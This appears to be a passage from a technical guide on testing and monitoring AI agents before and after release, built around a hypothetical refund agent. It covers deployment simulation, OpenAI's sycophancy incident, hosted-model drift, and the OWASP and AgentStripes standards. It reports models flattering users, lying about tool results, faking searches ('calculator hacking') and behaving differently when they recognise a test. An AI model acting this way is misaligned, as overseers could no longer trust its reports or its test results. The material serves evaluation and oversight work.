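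The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update also used for a new training signal. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well in the test too. The invoice company would make a similar mistake if it trained its agent on customer satisfaction and then used satisfaction to decide on release, because customers are usually happy to receive refunds they aren't owed.

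OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Together, though, they may have weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. This is another reason to test the complete release, as Song's manifest requires.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company that expects to need a rollback should know how long one takes, because an agent that makes 400 refunds a day would make another 400 during a 24-hour rollback.

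OpenAI then changed its launch criteria. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for made-up facts and deception mainly tracked progress. The company committed to treating deception and problems with reliability, personality and similar behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch. Indirect measurements or testers' judgements can be enough to block one, even when an A/B test looks good. OpenAI also started adding sycophancy tests to the process and planned to let volunteers try some releases and give feedback before launch.

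Experienced testers will sometimes dislike a harmless change, so a company that stopped a release for every vague doubt would release very little. A reasonable compromise is to let a doubt delay the release for a day or two while the testers collect examples and someone turns them into a test. With GPT-4o, that might have been enough to discover that the model praised bad ideas.

### Replaying ordinary conversations with a new model

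The sycophancy tests and the tests for the long-running model came after the failures they detect. In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to look for failures earlier, which it calls deployment simulation. A new model answers a large random sample of real conversations that people had with its predecessor, and the developer examines the answers. The method has five steps, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), set out in detail:

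1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model Y. Keep each one up to a user's message and remove everything after it.
2. Have the new model X write the next response.
3. Search the responses with an automated auditor for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour c, and measure how often it occurs. This rate, r_c(X → Y), is the forecast.
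5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with X, and compare the actual rate r_c(X) with the forecast.

The last step makes the method unusually easy to check, because a forecast of 25 bad answers in 100,000 can be compared with what happens in real use. An ordinary safety score of 95% can't be checked this way because it isn't a prediction about real use.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and a program removed identifying information first. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims to have finished a task. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those uses.

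### An error factor of 1.5

Williams and colleagues measure each forecast by dividing the larger of the two rates by the smaller:

error factor = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that is twice or half the actual rate scores 2. For hateful content, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 25.1 responses in 100,000 and the actual rate was 39.0, so the score was 39.0 / 25.1 ≈ 1.55. This is close to the median of 1.5 across all the forecasts, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

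The table compares four of the forecasts with the rates that followed. All the rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.55 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
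| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator and pretends to have done a search. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would become much rarer, but it became three times as common.

A release gate has to allow for errors of this size. Suppose a company will accept at most 20 bad answers in 100,000 and the forecast is 15. If the forecast is too low by the median factor of 1.5, the actual rate will be 15 × 1.5 = 22.5, above the limit. To stay within the limit despite such an error, the company would have to require a forecast of no more than 20 / 1.5 ≈ 13. Half of the forecasts had larger errors than that, so serious misbehaviour needs a wider margin.

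The simulation also has to do better than simpler methods, such as OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble in the past. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

An even simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation did not beat this overall. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight of 11 cases. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change, which limits the practical use of this result.

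OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning recorded in advance. It registered a first set on 6 March, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts on 20 April. By then people were already using the model, but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide whether to release GPT-5.4.

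Much of the error seems fixable. Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where a perfect simulation would have reproduced the actual rates. The simulated rates differed, mainly for the kinds of misbehaviour with the worst forecasts. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference, since corrected, between the software that ran the simulation and the software that served ChatGPT. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5.

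Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only new kind of misbehaviour in the period studied. The automated auditor would have found it before release, but this is a single case of a fairly common problem, so the auditor's ability to find rarer ones is still uncertain.

### Whether models recognise the test

Most conventional tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seems to have relied mainly on obvious clues, such as questions worded like an exam.

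They also checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 62% of one group of alignment tests and 76% of another, but in about 0.1% of both real and simulated conversations. These measures would miss a model that recognised a test without writing that down.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test.

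This may be because models infer what a test is for and sometimes get it wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents only that they were in a test, the results did not change significantly. Telling agents the correct purpose raised their scores substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered their scores. An invoice agent that mistakes a safety test for a speed test might skip a check it would normally make.

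This is only mildly reassuring. A gate may reject some agents that would have behaved well, but an agent that correctly guesses the purpose of a test can still score better than it would in real use. A company can't correct for the gap by adjusting scores by a fixed amount, because the direction of the gap depends on what the agent guesses. OpenAI has started to measure the gap directly, and the invoice company could do the same by comparing its agent's test results with a sample of similar real cases.

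### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls to produce one answer, whereas a chat model only has to write it. Testing an agent with real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. A dummy tool that always returns "success" would be safe but unrealistic, and agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the tools. It tried this with 120,000 records of its employees' coding work with GPT-5.4 as the agent, to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave in the same jobs. The simulator had the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. If GPT-5.5 made the same call as GPT-5.4, the simulator could return the same result, including any error.

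To measure realism, Williams and colleagues gave a judge one real and one simulated run and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge and the imitator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might notice differences that this one missed.

In simulations of its own past jobs, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. This is evidence that the tools were simulated well, but it doesn't establish that forecasts for a new agent are accurate. GPT-5.5 was forecast to misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most respects.

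The invoice company could use the same method on a smaller scale. It would take last month's complaints, remove the customers' details, and have the new version handle them using a simulated payment service. An employee could then read every case where the two versions paid different amounts.

### Rare events

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. New kinds of misbehaviour have to be even more common to be detected. Williams and colleagues assumed that their auditor would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 responses. Allowing for chance, they could rule out only new kinds that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 responses.

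Most companies have far less data. At 400 refunds a day, the invoice company would need 500 days to collect 200,000 cases, and by then the oldest ones would be out of date.

Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which means including more of the risky cases and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose 2% of the company's complaints have documents attached, and the new version mishandles 0.5% of those. A random sample of 4,000 complaints would contain about 80 with attachments and would probably reveal no such failure. If the company instead replays 2,000 complaints with attachments, it should find about ten failures. It can then calculate that they add 0.02 × 0.5% = 0.01% to the overall failure rate. But the company has to know in advance that attachments are risky, so it still needs adversarial tests for dangers it can't identify from past conversations.

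### New uses and longer tasks

Old conversations are less informative when people start using a system differently. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor rose from 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat. Recent data is clearly preferable for a release decision, but the WildChat forecasts still identified the better of two models about 64% of the time, so the older conversations are useful to researchers without access to OpenAI's records.

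Past data will not help with a new use. If the company started letting its invoice agent negotiate payment plans, last month's records would contain no negotiations to test it on. The company would have to write those tests itself and start with a small group of customers.

Long tasks are a particularly difficult kind of new use. Earlier OpenAI models stopped when something blocked them, so records of their work probably contain few cases of an agent continuing for hours. A developer could give the new model an old task and let it run without a time limit, but Williams and colleagues note that the original record becomes less useful to the imitator once the new model's actions differ greatly from those recorded. After a few hours, the imitator might be inventing most of what the agent sees, and the test would then show how the agent behaves in an imaginary company rather than a real one.

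Deployment simulation might therefore have missed many of the failures that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model. OpenAI found them through limited use under close monitoring. A company can limit a new agent's working time as well as its users, letting it work for at most ten minutes before a person looks at the result, then for an hour, and then for a day. At each stage, the company would collect records of longer tasks, which it could replay with the next version.

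## Hosted models that change after the agent is released

Even after a carefully staged release, a company using a hosted model can't be sure that the agent handling complaints in the third month is the one it tested in the first. The provider can put a newer model behind the same name, compress the weights to save money, route some requests to differently configured machines, or introduce a fault in the software that runs the model. None of these changes alters the invoice agent's code, prompt or release manifest. Song observes that most changes in an agent's behaviour start outside the team that owns it, and that the team usually discovers them as faults in live use.

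### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced all three to the systems that serve the model and denied that the company ever lowers quality because of demand.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Models | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Servers set up for very long inputs answered ordinary requests | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
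| Wrong server settings | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 to 12 September |

The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

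Small error rates add up over an agent's many calls. If the invoice agent makes ten calls per refund and the provider routes each one separately, an error rate of 0.8% per call affects about 8% of refunds.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked samples by hand and released changes to small groups first. The evaluations did not reveal the problem, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its scores barely changed. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month.

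The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its serving software. It added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use. Only a check on those live systems could have revealed the routing error, since the model itself was fine.

Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on 17 September in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025). The routing fix was still being rolled out to Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude. A company should therefore run its own tests before it resumes normal service, even if the provider's status page shows no open incidents.

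### Three product changes in Claude Code

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had become worse, although the model and its servers were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not companies that called the model directly.

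On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. The company's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse answers much faster. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

An update on 26 March was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without its reasoning for earlier steps. Code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

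On 16 April, Anthropic added a standing instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and normally 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no regressions, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It now runs broad tests on each model for every change to its standing instructions, and has promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality.

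Pinning the model version would not have prevented any of this. The invoice company can also pin the toolkit and set the reasoning effort instead of accepting the default. Its tests need to include a case where the agent resumes work on a complaint after a long pause, because the bug of 26 March could have made an agent forget it had already checked for an earlier refund.

### Comparing a model's answers with a reference

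Outsiders can check a hosted model by comparing its answers with those from a reference they trust. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested statistically whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model with the same settings. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each source.

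Their measure of similarity, S, is the share of positions at which two answers match. The distance between a reference P and a hosted model Q is

D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

where each S is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose answers from the same source match at 30% of positions, and answers from different sources at 28.5%. Then D = 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.57 = 0.03. To find out whether chance could explain this, a program can mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the random groups are at least as far apart.

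In simulations, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 of the addresses, called endpoints, at which providers offer Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

A hosted model that differs from the original isn't necessarily worse at a task. Across providers, distance from Meta's weights correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy on a programming test (R² = 0.39). But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

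The invoice company can use this method without the weights by taking the same endpoint's answers from an earlier date as the reference. This would detect a change since that date, but not a model that was wrong from the start.

### Cheaper probes for frequent checks

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Gao and colleagues' test every hour would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $0.14 for the paper's own method. That method sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities, which express how likely the model was to produce each of several possible tokens. It averages these values over repeated requests and compares them with earlier averages. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of extra training.

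Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 hourly results with the previous 24, and raised an alarm only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two would not share details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, the number of correct alarms is unknown. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

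*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only text output. It uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, the model answers such a prompt sometimes with one word and sometimes with the other, but even a tiny change to the weights can make it give the same word every time. To find these prompts, a program sends many random short inputs three times each and keeps those with varying answers. It then collects 50 answers to each as a baseline, and later checks for changes by collecting three new answers to each of five prompts.

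Three answers to an evenly balanced prompt agree by chance 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence. Agreement on all five prompts would happen by chance only about once in a thousand checks. Over 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, showing that on 29 January 2026 the provider began sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

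Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to choose from a few letters, numbers or colours, since each model has its own favourites. An audit uses five such questions and 250 requests, and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. Each question gives a p-value pᵢ, and the program combines them with the Cauchy combination test. With equal weights, this is

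T = average of tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π)

p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

If the five values are 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the combined p is about 0.005. Their ordinary average, 0.44, would hide the difference that one question revealed. The method detected most substitutions among 16 models, but a change of settings could also trigger it.

### Honest providers that differ

Providers choose their own temperatures, standing instructions and penalties for repeated words, often without documenting them, so comparing their answers with a single reference can flag an honest provider. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this by running the advertised model locally and measuring how unlikely each returned answer is under that model. It first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which removes most of the effect of different settings. It then counts the answers that are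 still far too unlikely and compares that number with the numbers from honest configurations.

On 26 honest endpoints, *API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a provider used another model for 10% of answers, the method detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never in one setting. Gao and colleagues' test, once adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, detected none of the 10% substitutions it was tried on. However, *API-TAIL* needs the weights of the advertised model, so it can't check Claude or GPT.

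Small shares are hard to detect with any method. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests needed:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests that a different model answers, q is the chance that one of its answers reveals the substitution, and δ is the accepted chance of missing the substitution. In an experiment with a small compressed model, the best prompt had q = 0.42. With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, detection requires about 72 requests. If ε were 0.8%, as in the first weeks of Anthropic's routing error, it would require about 890.

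### Moonshot's vendor verifier

For an agent, a model's tool calls matter more than its wording. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many other companies host them. Users complained that the same model called tools reliably at some providers and badly at others. The company's *K2 Vendor Verifier* therefore sends 4,000 fixed requests to each provider and compares the responses with those of the official service.

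Trigger similarity measures whether a provider's copy calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. Precision P is the share of the provider's tool calls that the official service also made, and recall R is the share of the official calls that the provider also made. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that have the required format. These are some of the results for the model Kimi K2 0905 on 15 November 2025:

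| Provider | Tool calls | Correct format | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Groq's tool calls were all well formed, but its decisions about when to call a tool differed too often from the official service's. Together's decisions matched closely enough, but some of its calls were malformed. A company that checked only one of these measures would have missed one provider's problem.

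Moonshot based the 80% threshold on how much the scores of its own official service varied. In repeated tests, the service averaged 84% and its lowest score was 82.7%, so it would have failed a 95% threshold. For another model, K2 Thinking, the average was 76%, and Moonshot set the threshold at 73%.

Differences like these can arise without dishonesty. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Kimi K2 0905 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The weights were Moonshot's own, but the first test produced only 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 on Moonshot's official service. The software left out the marker for the start of the model's turn, turned empty messages into stray text in the prompt, and discarded tool calls with slightly unusual identifiers. After repairs to the prompt template, 1,007 of 1,325 calls were valid. Many of the remaining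 failures were calls to tools that weren't in the request, which Moonshot's service prevents while the model generates its output.

Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader version that Moonshot released in April 2026. This version first checks that the provider enforces the right settings, then tests images, long answers, tool calls and programming. Long answers can expose compression damage that doesn't show in short ones. The complete run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so it is better suited to choosing a provider than to daily monitoring. *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, from the independent testing toolkit EvalScope, includes stored answers from the official service, so users don't have to collect them.

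Neither measure of tool calling checks whether the call was right. A provider could score perfectly on both while its copy of the model refunds the wrong customer, as long as the call is well formed and comes at the right time. The invoice company also has to compare the customer and the amount.

### Probes and alarms for the invoice agent

The company can combine cheap probes that detect almost any change with slower ones that show whether refunds have become worse:

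1. When the agent passes its release tests, pin the most specific model version the provider offers, and record the provider, region and settings in the release manifest.
2. Choose five short questions of the kind Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues use, and 100 past complaints with simulated tools. For each complaint, store the correct tool, recipient and amount.
3. Run both sets at different times of day for two weeks to measure normal variation.
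4. From then on, run the short questions every hour and the complaints every day. Start each one as a new conversation, so that the provider does not send them all to the same server.
5. If the short questions raise an alarm, run the complaints at once. If the complaints also fail, stop automatic refunds and switch to the fallback version.
6. When the provider announces a new version or a retirement date, repeat the full release tests and a staged rollout before moving to the new version.

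Suppose the agent normally handles 95 of the 100 complaints correctly. The company might set the alarm at 11 or more errors. If every complaint has the same chance of success and the runs are independent, the binomial distribution gives the following results:

| True success rate | Chance of an alarm each day |
|---|---|
| 95% (no change) | 1% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 85% | 90% |

That means about four false alarms a year. A lasting drop to 90% would have an 80% chance of raising an alarm within three days. A payment to a stranger should raise an alarm immediately, whatever the total.

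Hourly checks need stricter limits because a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms over the 8,760 checks in a year. Requiring a second, independent check to confirm each alarm would reduce this to about one a year. It would also make intermittent faults easier to miss, so the company should record unconfirmed alarms and investigate if several occur in a week.

The fallback could be an older version or the same model from another provider. During Anthropic's routing error, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and 16% on Anthropic's own service, so switching would have avoided most of the problem. The company running the agent has to test the fallback in advance and record a separate baseline for it, since another provider's copy may call tools differently. If no tested fallback is available, the agent can prepare refunds for an employee to send.

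These checks cost little to run. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring with five prompts costs $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, though models that reason before answering cost more. If each test complaint costs two cents, running 100 a day costs $730 a year. The staff time spent investigating alarms will probably cost more than the checks themselves. The company should also take complaints from its own employees seriously, because Anthropic's users noticed both sets of problems before its evaluations detected them.

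### What a developer cannot establish from outside

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't tell whether an alarm was caused by a substituted model, a hidden instruction, an added tool or another change in the serving software. The company can still act on the alarm, since the agent's behaviour has changed whatever the cause, but it can't use the alarm alone to accuse the provider of substituting the model.

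*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not certify a provider as faithful, because the test covers only the samples examined. After 100 passes, Zhou's bound for repeated checks still allows up to 3% of answers to differ, the same limit as for 100 clean test runs.

A dishonest provider could also recognise the probes and use the advertised model only for them. The cheapest probes, such as a single letter sent every hour, are the easiest to recognise. Real complaints with the customers' details changed are much harder to pick out, especially if the company replaces some of them each month. Providers of official services have less reason to cheat, but the company still has no independent reference for a closed model. If the provider was already serving compressed weights when the company recorded its baseline,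 every later check would pass.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle show which model produced an answer, but the provider has to cooperate. They can also be slow, and one method that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. The payment connector's refund limits apply whichever model sent the request.

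## Criteria set by standards and law

The invoice company set its own alarm limit for the hosted model, 11 errors in 100 complaints, without needing outside approval. A customer or a government may want criteria that the company did not choose. Those criteria must turn a general worry, such as "the provider might change the model", into something an outsider can check. Standards bodies mostly do this with lists of checks, which companies adopt voluntarily or because a contract requires it. Legislatures impose duties but rarely specify test scores.

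### From a risk to a requirement

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a list of this kind. OWASP is a non-profit community best known for its guides to security flaws in web software. The current stable version, 1.0, has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that serve customers, process personal data or make decisions with real consequences, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. OWASP advises most production systems, which would include the invoice agent, to aim for at least Level 2.

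*C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* is the chapter most relevant to release. Its April 2026 text has 28 requirements, with nine at Level 1, ten at Level 2 and nine at Level 3. Each begins with "Verify that", so a reviewer knows what to look for.

One requirement is that a company must repeat its safety tests on the compressed copy of a model before deploying it, and keep the results as a separate record linked to that copy's version or hash. A reviewer can compute the hash of the running model and ask for the matching test record. If there isn't one, the company has failed the requirement.

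The table summarises the main requirements on release.

| Subject | Level 1 | Added at Level 2 | Added at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | An inventory of deployed models; signatures on all model files, checked at deployment and on loading | | Records of training data, test results and approved uses; a map of the services that depend on each model |
| Testing | Safety tests with defined pass marks | Tests of tools, connectors and memory; repeat tests of compressed copies; permanent records of every change | A failed test blocks deployment automatically, unless authorised staff approve an exception and document the reason |
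| Rollout | | Gradual rollout with automatic rollback; restoring the complete model state in one step | Emergency shutdown within a set time, including the agent's tools and credentials |
| Hosted models | An inventory of providers, versions and fallbacks | New tests after a provider's change; logs of the exact model identifier | Stop, or require approval, if the provider reveals too little |

OWASP requires a company to define a pass mark at Level 1, but a failed test blocks deployment automatically only at Level 3. The chapter aims for models to pass their tests before deployment, so people have to enforce this at the lower levels. For an agent that sends money, it would make sense to adopt the Level 3 rule even if the rest of the system stays at Level 2. OWASP lets companies choose a target level according to risk, and they can exceed it in places.

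The standard also doesn't set the pass mark. A company could set its threshold at resisting only half of all attacks, and a reviewer who followed the wording strictly could still mark the requirement as met. OWASP acknowledges this limit, describing AISVS as a set of technical controls and leaving risk assessment methods to other frameworks.

Some of the Level 1 requirements are harder to meet than they look. Few publishers on public model hubs sign their files, so a company that uses an unsigned model would probably have to inspect and sign the files itself. The wording "signed by authorized entities" seems to allow this, although such a signature can reveal only changes made after the inspection.

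The rollback rule covers weights, configurations and dependencies such as safety models, but it doesn't name prompts or tool definitions, which another requirement puts under version control. A company could therefore keep good records of both and still restore an old prompt alongside a new refund tool. In an earlier example, that mismatch gave a customer $1.20 instead of $120. Song's release manifest is stricter here because it restores everything together.

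### Requirements for hosted models

The invoice company doesn't hold the weights of its hosted model, so it can't sign or hash them. The chapter has four requirements for this situation. The company would list the provider, the endpoint, the model's identifier, its version where available, and any fallback. Its logs would record the exact identifier the provider returned with each answer, or state that the provider returned none. A change of model, version or routing would trigger new security tests before the agent continued high-risk work. At Level 3, the agent would have to stop or get explicit approval if the provider did not supply enough information to verify the model or learn of changes.

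The trigger for new tests is the weak point, because the company must first find out that something changed. During Anthropic's routing error in 2025, the identifier would presumably have stayed the same, so the logs would have looked normal and no new tests would have started. A company can close much of this gap by treating a failed daily behaviour test as a change by the provider, even if the provider has announced nothing.

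The Level 3 rule is a sensible default for payments, but the alternative, "explicit approval", could become a formality. If no suitable provider supplies the information, a manager will probably approve the model anyway. Approval is more useful if it expires after a few months and lists what the company will do instead, such as keeping refunds below a fixed limit.

OWASP warns that requirement numbers can change between versions and recommends including the version in citations, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3". Otherwise, a contract that demands only "AISVS Level 2" could mean something different a year later.

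### AgentStripes and the strength of evidence

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades a single release of an agent from 0 to 7 "stripes". It covers 40 capabilities, meaning safeguards and good engineering practices such as a limit on how long the agent can run. Each capability gets a rating r from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and the evidence for it gets a separate credit e. The method distinguishes between evidence from reading a manual, reading the code and watching the agent run.

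| Best evidence for the safety behaviours | Credit e | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 | 2 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 | 2 |
| The developer's own test runs | 0.85 | 4 |
| A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 | 6 |
| Runs in the assessor's sandbox | 1.00 | 6 |
| Tests by a party independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 | 7 |

The credit for one capability is c = (r/3) × e. The score S is a weighted average of these credits, where the weight w is 3, 2 or 1 depending on how much harm a weakness could cause:

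S = 100 × Σwc / Σw

Every 12.5 points earn one stripe. Suppose an assessor looked at only two capabilities of the invoice agent. Approval of large refunds has a weight of 3, a rating of 2 and evidence from code, so c = (2/3) × 0.70 ≈ 0.467. The description of the agent's limits has a weight of 2, a rating of 3 and evidence from documentation, so c = 0.50. Then

S = 100 × (3 × 0.467 + 2 × 0.50) / 5 ≈ 48

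which is enough for three stripes. The example also exposes an oddity in the scoring. An excellent safeguard that exists only on paper earns slightly more credit than an adequate one that the assessor found in the code.

The gates limit the damage from such trade-offs. An agent's final level is the lowest of its score level and the limits set by three gates:

- The basics gate holds an agent at 0 if it lacks a documented purpose, instructions for running it, clear tool descriptions or basic protection of passwords and keys.
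- The safety gate holds it at 1 unless six safeguards are at least adequate. Runs must have a limit, errors must come to light, untrusted text must stay separate from instructions, actions with real effects must need approval or have other constraints, secrets must be safe, and any code the agent writes must run in isolation.
- The demonstration gate sets the limits in the table's last column. Above level 2, somebody has to show the safety behaviours in actual runs.

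The invoice agent in the example would stop at level 2 because nobody has shown that its safeguards work. If the approval rule existed only in the prompt, the rule could be rated 1 at most, and the agent would stop at level 1 however well it did elsewhere.

The demonstration gate requires at least 20 attack cases to test whether an agent resists hidden instructions. The cases must come from a published suite that the developer kept out of its own work. Each case runs at least five times, and no attack may cause an action with real consequences in any run. The resulting minimum of 100 clean runs rules out only failure rates above about 3%.

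### Results for thirty agents

Naik and colleagues assessed 30 public Python agents from GitHub, each with at least 500 stars. Three AI judges rated each agent from extracts of its code and documentation. Nobody ran the agents, so none could be rated above level 2.

Eighteen agents received a definite level, 17 at level 1 and one at level 2. The other 12 received a range, 0 to 1 for nine agents and 1 to 2 for three. Each time, the judges had abstained on some mandatory capability because the relevant file or passage was in the release but not in the extracts. The nine possible zeros therefore result from the procedure, and none of these agents is known to lack a basic capability.

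The gates affected the agents' levels much more than the scores did. Eighteen of the 30 agents scored high enough for three stripes, but the safety gate alone held 20 agents back. If the safety gate had required a rating of 1 instead of 2, 13 agents would have ended at a different level. Naik and colleagues chose this threshold by judgement and have not compared it with real incidents. They also revised the rules after seeing early results. Under the earlier rules, the same ratings put 26 agents at level 1, four at level 2 and none at level 0.

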